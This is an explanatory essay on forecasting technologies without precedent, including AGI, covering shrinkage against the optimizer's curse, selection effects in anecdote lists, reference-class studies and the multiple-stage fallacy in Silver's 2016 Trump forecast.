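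To see how large the effect can be, suppose that ten technologies have true impacts with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on an arbitrary scale. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. A forecaster estimates each impact with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Assume that the impacts and errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

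The estimates vary more than the true impacts because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top estimate is

1.54 × √2 = 2.18

Real differences between the technologies account for half the variance in the estimates, and error accounts for the rest. The winner is still the best choice available, but on average only half of its estimated advantage is real, so its expected true impact is 2.18/2 = 1.09.

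The more technologies the forecaster assesses, the more the highest estimate exceeds that technology's true impact on average. With two candidates, the expected highest estimate is 0.80 and the expected true impact of that technology is 0.40. With 100 candidates, these values are 3.55 and 1.77.

The same error can greatly inflate a probability. Suppose a technology counts as transformative if its true impact is above 2, and the winner's estimated impact is 2.18. A forecaster who takes the estimate at face value, allowing only for random error around it, will give the technology a 57% chance of being transformative. If she also accounts for the rarity of such high impacts, she will expect a true impact of 1.09, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The chance of exceeding 2 is then about 10%, still well above the 2.3% for a technology she knows nothing about.

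The remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average before comparing them, which statisticians call shrinkage. *The Shrinkage Trilogy* (2020) summarises work by the statistician Erik van Zwet and colleagues on this and related problems. Van Zwet and Eric Cator argue that shrinkage is important for reducing bias, because noisy estimates tend to be too large, although people often see it as a way to make estimates less variable but more biased. Kahneman and Tversky used a version of this correction when they advised the publisher to keep only 60% of the gap between a hunch and average sales.

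Here the forecaster should keep half of each gap, and she then needs no extra correction for the number of candidates. But the right fraction depends on how noisy each estimate is, and estimates for speculative technologies are usually noisier than those for familiar ones. Suppose a speculative technology has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and a familiar one has an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The fraction to keep is the share of variance that comes from real differences in impact, which is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, for the speculative technology and 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, for the familiar one. Their expected impacts are therefore 0.6 and 1.2, which reverses their ranking.

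Shrinkage requires an average, which the forecaster has to get from some reference class. It also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If the same enthusiasts assessed all ten technologies and exaggerated each by the same amount, the average estimate is too high by that amount, and moving the estimates towards it leaves the exaggeration in place.

### Collections of famous mistakes

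Arguments about whether anyone can forecast technology often rely on anecdotes. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser has pointed out that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible list predictions that came true, while people who think it isn't list predictions that failed. Someone can likewise dismiss a new technology by listing earlier ones that never lived up to their promise, or argue for taking it seriously by listing experts who said that aeroplanes were impossible. Such lists push the forecast down or up without showing how often enthusiasts or sceptics are wrong.

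Lists of failed prophecies of doom are also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be around to record a prediction of human extinction that came true. Survivors would see that every such prediction had failed so far, whether the danger had been large or small.

The best-known examples of mistaken sceptics come from flight and nuclear physics. In *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord used them to argue that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, their record is not good enough for people to stake their lives on it. Yudkowsky made similar points in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Both cited these three cases:

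- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Ord wrote that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Four years later, in Ord's account, he was overseeing the first one.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years. The two of them flew in 1903.

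*Failures in technology forecasting* is a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky by a writer who worked with Convergence Analysis. The writer agreed with much of what they concluded but found the cases less clear than they had suggested, partly because of details in Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's dismissal irritated Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the prediction helped bring about its own failure. There is also some debate about when Szilard had the idea, and Rutherford may have been deliberately hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%, and a single success doesn't show that he was wrong. The only evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908. He may have misremembered or embellished the prediction, or he may have made it only out of frustration after a bad day.

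The reply also covers Yudkowsky's broader use of nuclear weapons as an example. The weapons took most of the world by surprise in 1945, but the American project was so secret that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. The case therefore shows that outsiders can miss a technology that a government is hiding in wartime, but it is weaker evidence about technologies developed more openly.

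Several readers thought these objections missed the point. One argued that if Rutherford's dismissal provoked the discovery, the future looks even less predictable. The same reader said the reply offered only speculation against the story about Wright. Another said that an expert who privately thinks 10% and publicly says "remote" misleads the public as much as an expert who is wrong. Fermi's 10% also meant that, four years before the first reactor, he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. On this view, even the best-informed person knew too little to forecast the technology, whatever number he gave.

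The readers were right that the stories still support Ord's warning. He only needed to show that a confident dismissal doesn't guarantee safety, and one clear failure shows that. But the stories can't show how often experts are wrong. The reply's writer guessed that Ord and Yudkowsky either searched for examples that fitted their argument or picked fitting ones they already knew. Either way, they would have found a few good examples whether experts were usually right or wrong.

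Suppose experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies. A writer looking for four wrong dismissals could find them whether the experts were right 99% of the time, which leaves 10 wrong dismissals, or 1% of the time, which leaves 990. Finding four therefore hardly helps to distinguish the two cases. By contrast, four dismissals picked at random would be about 96 million times as likely to all prove wrong if the experts were right 1% of the time as if they were right 99% of the time.

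Combining a list of failed sceptics with a list of failed enthusiasts does not fix this, because a forecaster would still not know how many correct predictions each side had made. Davidson proposed a study that could provide the missing number by gathering ambitious predictions about technology from around 1850 to 1920 and counting the share that came true. The researcher would need to take the predictions from sources chosen in advance, such as every issue of a particular magazine, because the predictions people still quote today are already a selected sample.

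### Two checks on a single forecast

A forecaster can easily make a plausible case for one technology without noticing that the same reasoning would apply to many others. Davidson used two checks against this, both of which compare a forecast for AGI with a total that also covers other technologies.

Davidson's first check is whether a forecaster who gives AGI a good chance because a serious field is working on it could reason the same way about the other technologies that scientific fields are trying to build. If the chances then add up to several transformative technologies every decade, her method is too generous. He supposed that fields were pursuing ten such technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. The average chance per technology for the decade must then be below 0.5/10, or 5%. This holds even if the technologies affect each other, because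 expected numbers can still be added.

To turn this into a limit on the first-trial probability, the model also needs the number of years each field has already spent trying. If each has 100 failed years behind it, the calculation is

10/(N − 1 + 100 + 10) < 0.05, so N > 91

This is close to Davidson's limit of 1/100. His stricter assumption, that fewer than 0.25 technologies would arrive, gives N > 291, close to his other limit of 1/300. If the fields had only just started, N would have to exceed 191 or 391, because there would be no failures to lower the chance.

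The check also depends on how many technologies are on the list. If the forecaster lists 30 candidates and still expects fewer than 0.5 successes, N has to exceed 491 after 100 failed years. Davidson thought the idea highly relevant in principle but put very little weight on the exact numbers. The check limits only the average probability across the technologies. A total of 0.5 is consistent with one technology having a 30% chance and nine having just over 2% each, if the forecaster has good reason to single one out.

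His other check uses the historical frequency of transformative developments, of which he assumed there had been two. AGI is only one of the things that could transform the world in a given year, so its chance should be lower than the chance that something does. This class is also defined by impact, but it avoids the defect of the steam, electricity and computing list because it counts all the periods in which nothing transformative happened.

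Davidson reached his limit of 1/130 by weighting each year by the technological progress made in it, because a typical year in ancient times was much less likely to produce a breakthrough than a year is now. Other figures in his report show roughly how this works. He estimated how many modern years of progress the period from 5000 BC to 1956 was worth, counting an average year since 1956 as one. The result was 168 when he weighted years by world population, 220 when he used economic growth, and 139 when he used French income per person as a measure of technological progress. Adding the 64 years to 2020 gives totals of 232, 284 and 203. Two developments in those periods give yearly chances of 1/116, 1/142 and about 1/102, a range that includes his limit. The match is only approximate, since farming began before 5000 BC.

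The forecast depends heavily on how the years are weighted. Two developments in about 7,000 unweighted years would give a yearly chance of 1/3,500 and a forecast of under 0.5% for AGI by 2036, compared with 7.7% using the weighted yearly chance of 1/130.

Two events also give only a rough estimate of a rate. If such developments happen at random, at a constant rate per unit of progress, a standard 90% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.4 to 6.3. The yearly chance could then be as low as 1/730 or as high as 1/41. Someone who thinks AGI would have a greater effect than any earlier technology has no past cases to count, and can't tell from the record whether such an event is rare or impossible.

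### Whether a large impact makes a technology unlikely

People often object to forecasts of AGI on the grounds that its effects would be too large to be realistic. Under the assumptions of Davidson's historical check, this objection justifies starting from a probability of less than 7.7% for AGI by 2036, but it does not justify ignoring the possibility.

The objection also conflates whether anyone will build the technology with whether it will have the predicted effect. An extremely high estimate of impact is a good reason to doubt the estimate, because of the optimizer's curse. But a technology can work as its designers intended and still have only a modest effect. A high estimate is a reason to doubt that anyone will build the technology only if higher-impact technologies tend to be harder to build.

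Technologies with large potential impact may often be harder to build than others. A valuable technology attracts people who want to build it, so if it were easy, someone would probably have done it already. Much of AGI's predicted impact also comes from its breadth, which makes it harder to build. A machine that can perform virtually any cognitive task has to manage the hardest ones.

The argument that someone would have developed a technology already if it were possible is strong only if you expected success to be easy. Davidson tested this by starting with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and updating on 64 years of failure. That chance rises to 67% if the first-trial probability was 1/10, because the long delay is then surprising, but only to 23% if it was 1/300.

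Earlier failures are also weaker evidence if some necessary input was missing at the time. Failed attempts to build aeroplanes before there were light, powerful engines did not show that aeroplanes were impossible. For AGI, the missing input may have been computing power, which is the argument for counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the later start raises the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19%.

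Some technologies also have a large impact for reasons that have little to do with technical difficulty. The shipping container is a steel box that transformed world trade because ports, railways and shipping companies adopted the same sizes, so its impact is a poor guide to how hard it was to invent.

Good direct evidence about a technology can outweigh a starting probability based on impact. For example, a 7.7% chance that AGI will arrive by 2036 is odds of 1 to 12. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't raises the odds to 10 to 12, or about 45%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if it won't lowers them to 1 to 120, or 0.8%.

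Davidson gave several examples in which direct evidence makes his method nearly useless. If Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, a forecaster can use that date instead of a reference class. The number of transistors on a chip grew so steadily for decades that extending the trend gave better forecasts than a reference class would. A large settlement on Mars would need years of visible preparation, so a forecaster who sees none can rule it out for the near future.

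Direct evidence is also why he thought his method would not give absurdly high chances to things like finding the philosopher's stone, the substance alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. No serious scientific field is working on it, and people have failed to find it for centuries. By contrast, most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle, and the human brain shows that a generally intelligent system can exist. Both the stone and AGI would have an enormous impact, so impact alone can't explain why AGI deserves a much higher probability.

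His own model does not use direct evidence of what AI systems can do. When he updated it to reflect that nobody had built AGI by 2025, its central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. The estimate would have fallen by the same amount whether AI research had stalled since 2020 or had come within a year of success. A forecaster who knows which of these is closer to the truth has good reason to move far from the model's estimate.

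The forecaster still has to judge how strong her evidence is, and selection effects can distort that judgment too. To say that an impressive prototype is ten times as likely for a technology that will succeed as for one that will fail, she needs to know how often failed technologies had impressive prototypes. People are least likely to have recorded those cases.

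## What studies show about picking comparison cases

Even with complete records, a forecaster has to choose which past cases to compare with the new one. Researchers have tested ways to make that choice, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, such as how well a film will sell or whether a country will test a missile. These questions have far more precedents than a transformative technology does.

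### Cases that come to mind

People tend to start with the cases they remember. Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer ran a survey on beliefs about COVID in 2020, which prompted them to model how people judge risks they have little or no experience of. In the model, published in a 2024 paper, people imagine the new event by recalling experiences that resemble it. Recalling some experiences makes others harder to recall, and experiences from an unrelated area of life can bias the estimate.

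People often recall very few comparison cases. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, an article for executives, reports that the head of a major film studio typically used one earlier film, and never more than two, to forecast a new film's revenue.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that forming a reference class of analogies worked better for private-equity investment decisions than relying on a few cases the decision maker already knew. In their second study, on film revenues, a method that combined a reference class with judgments of how similar each case was to the new one produced better forecasts than regression models.

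McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise in which a group at a private-equity company forecast the return on one of its current investments by tracing the steps needed to meet its targets. The median forecast was about 50%. The group then used a table to compare the investment with categories of similar ones, and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on the closest matches. The investment was still running, so we can't tell from this gap alone which figure was more accurate, but to keep the 50% forecast, the group would have to explain why this investment should do so much better than similar ones.

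Asking for cases more systematically also seems to help. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, had experts predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. In the structured method, an expert lists analogies, rates how similar each is to the conflict, and matches each analogy's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't ignore an inconvenient analogy at the last step. With this method, 46% of the forecasts were right.

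The figure was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. But experts were not assigned to that group at random. Someone who has lived through a similar conflict and can name another probably knows more about such conflicts, and might have done better with any method. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, however many experts take part.

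### Whether the most similar case is the best guide

Manufacturers face a mild version of forecasting without precedent when they launch a new product. It has no sales history, so they may borrow the sales pattern of an earlier product. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) compared several ways of choosing that earlier product. From a database of 97 electronic goods sold in the United States, the researchers took 23 older products as possible analogies and tried to forecast the annual sales of 21 products launched from 1996 onwards, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones.

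They described sales with the Bass model, which assumes that some buyers decide for themselves and others imitate people who already own the product. If m people will eventually buy it and Y have bought it so far, the model predicts that sales in the next year will be

p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

The number p measures how readily people buy without prompting, and q measures how strongly they imitate. Suppose m is 10 million, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. Sales in the first year are 0.02 × 10 million, or 200,000. In the second year, 9.8 million people have yet to buy. Independent buyers account for 196,000 sales and imitators for 0.4 × 0.02 × 9.8 million, or about 78,000, for a total of about 274,000.

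Goodwin and colleagues took p and q from the earlier products, but took m from the new product's own later sales. Forecasters don't have those sales before a launch, so real forecasts would probably be worse than the study's. This table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's average annual sales.

| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 14% |
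| The best of the 23 analogies, known only afterwards | 30% |
| Average of all 23 analogies | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 54% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59% |
| The single most similar | 65% |
| One analogy picked at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics, from two sources | 69% and 103% |

The researchers judged similarity on 13 characteristics, such as whether the product was portable, whether it was mainly for entertainment, and how many days someone on an average income had to work to afford it. The most similar product on these measures was not a significantly better guide than one picked at random. Using several products helped, and how the researchers chose them seemed to matter little. When they picked at random, most of the gain came from increasing the number of products from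 one to five or six.

For DVD players, forecasts based on the single most similar earlier product had an average error of 113%, compared with 16% for forecasts based on the five most similar together. But using more cases doesn't always reduce the error. For the personal video recorder, the error was 164% with the most similar product and 269% with a weighted average of the three most similar. The personal video recorder was an outlier, and excluding it lowers the average error across products from 53% to 47% when forecasts use the five most similar.

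The 30% in the second row suggests that the data often contained a useful match. Part of that figure is luck, because the best of 23 candidates would look good in hindsight even if all 23 were equally suitable beforehand. Still, the 13 characteristics did not reliably identify the best match, although three researchers who knew the field had chosen them carefully.

The errors arose partly because the market had changed. Newer products had higher values of q, perhaps because the internet had strengthened word of mouth or because prices were falling faster. The regression forecasts of q were too low by 0.26 on average. In the example with p at 0.02, raising q from 0.4 to 0.66 moves peak sales from year nine to year seven. No weighting of the older products could have corrected for this change, because it happened after 1995.

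Being in the same industry was also a poor test of similarity. Goodwin and colleagues analysed published figures for 54 products in five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After adjusting for differences such as launch date and market size, they found that p and q did not differ significantly between the groups. A forecaster who chose "consumer electronics" as the class would therefore have learned little about how fast her product would spread.

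These comparisons leave out most failures. Goodwin and colleagues dropped products with no recorded sales, along with possible analogies that had fewer than five sales figures or a sales pattern that the model could not fit. This is reasonable for estimating the shape of a sales curve, but it excludes products such as one that a company withdrew after two years. Forecasters can therefore use the remaining 23 to help estimate how fast a product will spread if it sells, but not the chance that it will sell at all.

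### Averaging the classes that different people choose

If using several comparison cases improves a forecast, combining several people's choices of cases may improve it further. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues used this idea to develop Human Forest, a method for forecasting whether clinical trials will succeed. Each forecaster builds a reference class from a set of past trials, and the share of those trials that succeeded becomes her forecast. The researchers then average the forecasts. The method is named after the random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts past cases differently.

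Suppose, with invented figures, that three forecasters estimate a new cancer drug's chance of success, each using the success rate of a different group of drugs. The first uses all cancer drugs at the same stage, of which 30% succeeded. The second uses only drugs that work in a similar way, of which 45% succeeded. The third uses earlier drugs from the same company, of which 15% succeeded. The average of the three forecasts is 30%. If the drug succeeds, the individual forecasts have squared errors of 0.49, 0.3025 and 0.7225, with a mean of 0.505, while the average forecast has a squared error of 0.49. If the drug fails, the mean of the individual squared errors is 0.105, and the average forecast's squared error is 0.09.

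The average forecast beats the mean score by 0.015 in both cases because the gap equals the variance of the individual forecasts, whatever the outcome. Averaging therefore helps a forecaster who can't tell which class is right, since it does at least as well, on average, as picking a class at random. It can still do worse than the best class, and it doesn't correct an error that all the classes share. For example, if the set of past trials leaves out those that companies abandoned early, all three base rates will be too high.

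Forecasters using Human Forest also don't have to estimate a base rate from memory the way Seymour Fox did for Kahneman's textbook team. They choose which trials to compare, and the base rate comes from a count of those trials.

### Training people to look for a class

The Good Judgment Project tested whether people forecast better after learning to use comparison classes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of its four yearly tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Each year, participants chose among 100 to 150 questions that American intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to training that took less than an hour, and analysed the 213 to 399 people a year who had answered more than 30 questions.

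| Tournament | Brier score without training | Brier score with probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use a scale from 0 to 2. The gain is small but appeared every year, and because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain it.

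It is unclear how much of the gain came from comparison classes, because the training also covered averaging, statistical models and common biases. In the first tournament, Chang and colleagues gave another group a different course, which taught people to question assumptions and think through best and worst cases. That course did not teach comparison classes, but it improved scores by 11%. People can evidently gain as much from other kinds of careful thinking, at least on these questions.

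In the final year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used whenever they explained a forecast. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly associated with better accuracy. Forecasts with that box ticked had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for trained forecasters' explanations with no box ticked and 0.49 for explanations from the control group. Even people who had just taken the training ticked it in only 580 of their 6,714 explanations, about 9%.

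This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because forecasters chose when to use a class, and those who often looked for one may have been better forecasters anyway. Another principle, reviewing past forecasts to see what went wrong, was associated with much worse accuracy (an average score of 1.04). Chang and colleagues suggest that people mostly wrote such reviews after a forecast had gone badly, so the bad forecast probably caused the review. Comparison classes could similarly be linked to good scores without causing them.

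Chang and colleagues illustrate the use of several reference classes with the intelligence failure over Iraq. In 2002 American agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found that it had none. At the time of the invasion, 8 of 194 countries (4%) had or probably had nuclear weapons. Including chemical and biological weapons raised the share to 26 of 194 (13%). Among countries in the Middle East, it was 3 of 18 (17%). The three rates differ by a factor of four, but all are so far below near-certainty that the choice between them hardly matters.

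Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, which put it in a much smaller class with a higher base rate, so a defender of the agencies could fairly object to stopping at 17%. Chang and colleagues criticise the agencies for leaving no record of having considered any base rate, which meant nobody had to say how much of the gap their specific evidence could justify.

### Large classes and similar classes

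Kahneman and Tversky described, for books, a trade-off between a class with many cases and a class of close matches. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project's true chance of success is 20% and a forecaster can choose between three classes. The typical error from chance is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the class's underlying success rate and n is the number of cases. The combined error is the square root of the sum of two squares, that of the error from chance and that of the difference between r and 20%.

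| Class | Cases | Underlying success rate | Error from dissimilarity | Typical error from chance | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest matches | 10 | 20% | 0 points | 12.6 points | 12.6 points |
| Fairly similar projects | 50 | 24% | 4 points | 6.0 points | 7.2 points |
| All projects | 500 | 30% | 10 points | 2.0 points | 10.2 points |

In this example, the middle reference class is best. The ten closest matches have exactly the right underlying rate, but there is an 11% chance that none of them succeeded, which would give the forecaster a base rate of zero. If the "fairly similar" projects had been less similar, with an underlying rate of 35%, they would have been the worst of the three classes. The forecaster can calculate the error due to chance, but to calculate the error due to dissimilarity she would need to know the true probability she is trying to estimate.

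With enough past cases, a forecaster can avoid this problem by testing each way of choosing a class on cases with known outcomes. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) does this with records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm, the method finds past firms that were similar on one measure. For example, if a firm's operating margin (the share of sales left after operating costs) is 12%, the class might be every firm with a margin between 11% and 13% during the previous ten years. The forecast is the distribution of those firms' later sales growth.

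Building a class around each firm avoids a weakness of fixed categories. If analysts sort firms into ten size groups, a firm near the top of one group may have more in common with firms at the bottom of the next than with most of its own group. Theising and colleagues compared their method with fixed size groups and with the usual industry groups, and found that classes based on past operating margins were particularly good.

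Each method's score depended on where each firm's actual growth fell within its reference class. If a firm grew faster than 70% of its comparison firms had, its position is 0.7. If the forecasts are sound, these positions should be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with about a tenth of firms in each tenth of the range.

This test shows whether a class gives a misleading range of outcomes, but it is much less useful for judging whether choosing similar firms made the range usefully narrow, which matters for the trade-off between size and similarity. A forecaster who used every firm in the market as the class for every forecast could also get evenly spread positions, as long as the market stayed stable. Her forecasts would be right on average but wouldn't distinguish one firm from another, like those of a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30%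 of days.

Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, extended the method to several measures at once. He required each class to have at least 20 members, which in the example above would still leave a typical error from chance of about 9 points. As more measures are added, fewer firms match on all of them. Combining overlapping measures into a smaller set improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon.

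Both studies assume that the link between a firm's characteristics and its later growth stays roughly the same over time. Both are also limited to firms that survived. In Theising and colleagues' data, 97% of firms survive one year, but only 48% survive ten. A reference class built from ten-year growth rates therefore covers only about half of the firms a forecaster would want to include.

### The record of technology forecasts

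Studies that grade old technology forecasts are closer to the subject, but their results depend on which forecasts the researchers could find. In 2013 Fye and colleagues graded forecasts taken from published documents, many of which needed some interpretation before anyone could check them. Of the nine features they examined, only method and time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

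This sample is selective, since it could include only published forecasts that survived and were definite enough to grade. Quantitative methods also need data, so people may use them mostly for technologies that are already improving steadily. Part of these methods' advantage could come from being used on easier questions.

In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti graded forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. But the forecasters had selected which technologies to discuss, and people who write about future warfare probably concentrate on those that armed forces are already paying for, which are more likely to arrive than technologies in general. Grading a whole set of forecasts from one period at least keeps the failures in the sample.

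Muehlhauser's review found too little good evidence to judge how well people make long-range forecasts. Most old forecasts are too vague to score, and very few give a probability. If a writer predicted that 20 technologies would arrive within 25 years and 15 of them did, the 75% hit rate would be impressive only if many of the 15 had looked doubtful when the forecast was made.

Copying the comparisons used by people who foresaw an earlier breakthrough can backfire. In 2010, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economic forecasters to show that people who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall.

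Suppose 10 of 1,000 new products become huge successes. A cautious forecaster predicts that five will and is right about three. A reckless one predicts 200 and is right about eight, so she looks better to anyone who checks only the ten successes. But she was wrong about 194 of the 1,000 products, while the cautious forecaster was wrong about nine. If she justified her predictions by comparing each product with the early telephone, her eight correct predictions would make that comparison look like a far better guide than it was.

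### What carries over to a technology without precedents

The benefit of averaging applies most easily to forecasts of transformative technologies, because it follows from arithmetic regardless of subject. Looking beyond the first case that comes to mind also seems safe, since the investment and electronics studies both support it and it takes little effort.

Knowledge of which similarities matter is much harder to transfer. Theising and colleagues could learn that operating margins make good classes because they had hundreds of thousands of past observations to test. Davidson's class of transformative developments has two members, so nobody can check whether such events are best matched by their cost, their breadth or the number of people working on them. Goodwin and colleagues had far more cases, yet choosing the most similar product still worked no better than choosing one at random. This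 is a reason to distrust a forecast that rests on one supposedly closest precedent, such as electricity for AI, even if it really is the closest available.

Conditions are also less likely to stay the same over longer periods. In one industry, buying habits changed enough within a few decades to make forecasts based on earlier products inaccurate. Forecasters who compare a new technology with the industrial revolution rely on conditions from two centuries ago.

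Some parts of the question have useful precedents, though. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a Rand Corporation study of 44 pioneer chemical plants built by companies such as 3M and Texaco. On average, the plants cost more than twice their initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half of them were producing less than 75% of what their designers had planned, and a quarter were producing less than 50%.

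Pioneer plants are a better comparison class for the first commercial fusion plant than ordinary railway lines. On a budget of 1 billion, a forecaster using pioneer plants would expect a final cost of more than 2 billion, compared with about 1.45 billion using railway lines. She can make this comparison without data on earlier fusion plants, because she needs only projects that were new in a similar way.

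The fusion forecaster should also check what the recorded errors measure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that overruns come partly from honest optimism and partly from promoters who understate costs to win approval. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more than its published budget. According to the architect's son, politicians had published only an eighth of the real budget, and the overrun on the real budget was about 100%. A forecaster could use either number when adding the building to a reference class. If the fusion forecaster has an internal estimate that nobody has trimmed for political reasons, a correction based on published budgets would be too large.

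Even a well-chosen class may help with only a narrower question than the one the forecaster has in mind. McKinsey Quarterly claims that even ground-breaking innovations have a reference class, citing the music company EMI, which developed an early CT scanner in the 1970s. EMI had little experience of selling medical equipment, lost the market to better-established rivals and eventually withdrew. The record of other firms entering unfamiliar industries might well have alerted EMI's managers to this risk, but it would have been a bad guide to the prospects of the scanner itself, which hospitals around the world adopted.

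The fusion forecaster is in much the same position. She can find decent precedents for the cost of a first plant, the delay before a second one, and how quickly power companies replace old equipment. But to find precedents for the claim that cheap fusion would then transform the economy, she would have to widen the reference class until its members had little in common with fusion or with each other. None of these studies tested whether a base rate from such a loose class is more accurate than a careful guess.

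## Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps

A forecaster who lacks good precedents can list the steps that lead to an outcome and multiply their probabilities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver did this for Donald Trump's campaign to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver thought Trump had six stages to get through: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage:

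0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.6%, or about 2%

A month later Silver raised his estimate to about 5%, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't show that Silver made a mistake. Stronger evidence comes from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

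Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy: reaching a very low probability by multiplying understated probabilities of many steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his diagnosis and warns that this can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that happen.

### How small errors compound

Suppose each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened. The chance that all six happen is then 26%. A forecaster who underestimates each probability by a tenth, putting it at 72%, will get 14%, which is only 53% of the true product (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The same error would leave 28% of the true product with 12 steps and 8% with 24.

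Multiplication doesn't itself bias the answer downwards, though. If she overstates each step by a tenth, she gets 46%, which is 1.77 times too high. If each figure is a tenth too high or too low at random, the errors partly cancel, and the product is right on average but typically about 25% off in either direction. The product is consistently too low only if something lowers most of the estimates together.

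Silver's revisions show how sensitive a six-step product is to the probability of each step. An answer of 5% requires a 61% chance at each stage instead of 50%. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), the neuroscientist and election forecaster Sam Wang discusses Silver's later suggestion, made in looking back at his mistake, that his starting probability should have been 10% to 12%. That would have required a 68% to 70% chance at each stage, and few people could say with confidence whether a candidate's chance of surviving heightened scrutiny was 50% or 70%.

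### Steps that succeed or fail together

Each factor in the chain has to be a conditional probability. In the fusion example, using the overall 30% chance of cheap power instead of the 50% chance given a working plant would have cut the product from 12% to about 7%.

The error can be much larger in a longer chain. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance at each of six stages, but only because the forecaster doesn't know how popular he is. If he is popular, which is as likely as not, he has a 90% chance at every stage. If he isn't, he has a 10% chance at every stage. The probability that he passes all six is

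0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%

Multiplying the six overall chances would give 1.6%. The chain rule gives the right answer if the forecaster learns from each success. Once the candidate has passed the first stage, he is 90% likely to be popular, so his chance at the second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. By the fourth stage it is almost 90%:

0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 27%

In this example, a candidate who had passed four stages would have an 81% chance of passing the last two. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) considered this kind of dependence the main problem with Silver's estimate. The qualities that help a candidate win one stage help him win others, and a win also creates momentum.

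Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky suspected that people who know the rule still fail to apply it fully, because it is hard to imagine how far a surprising success would change their minds. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports some support for this from an experiment on the 1992 presidential election. One group of students watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won a particular swing state, then estimated the chance that a second state had gone the same way. Another group answered the same questions but only supposed the first result, and a control group heard nothing about a first state.

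The students who learned the first result gave an average estimate of 64%, while those who supposed it gave 53%, hardly more than the control group's 51%. The two states went the same way in 60% of the pairs, and the students who learned the result had smaller squared errors.

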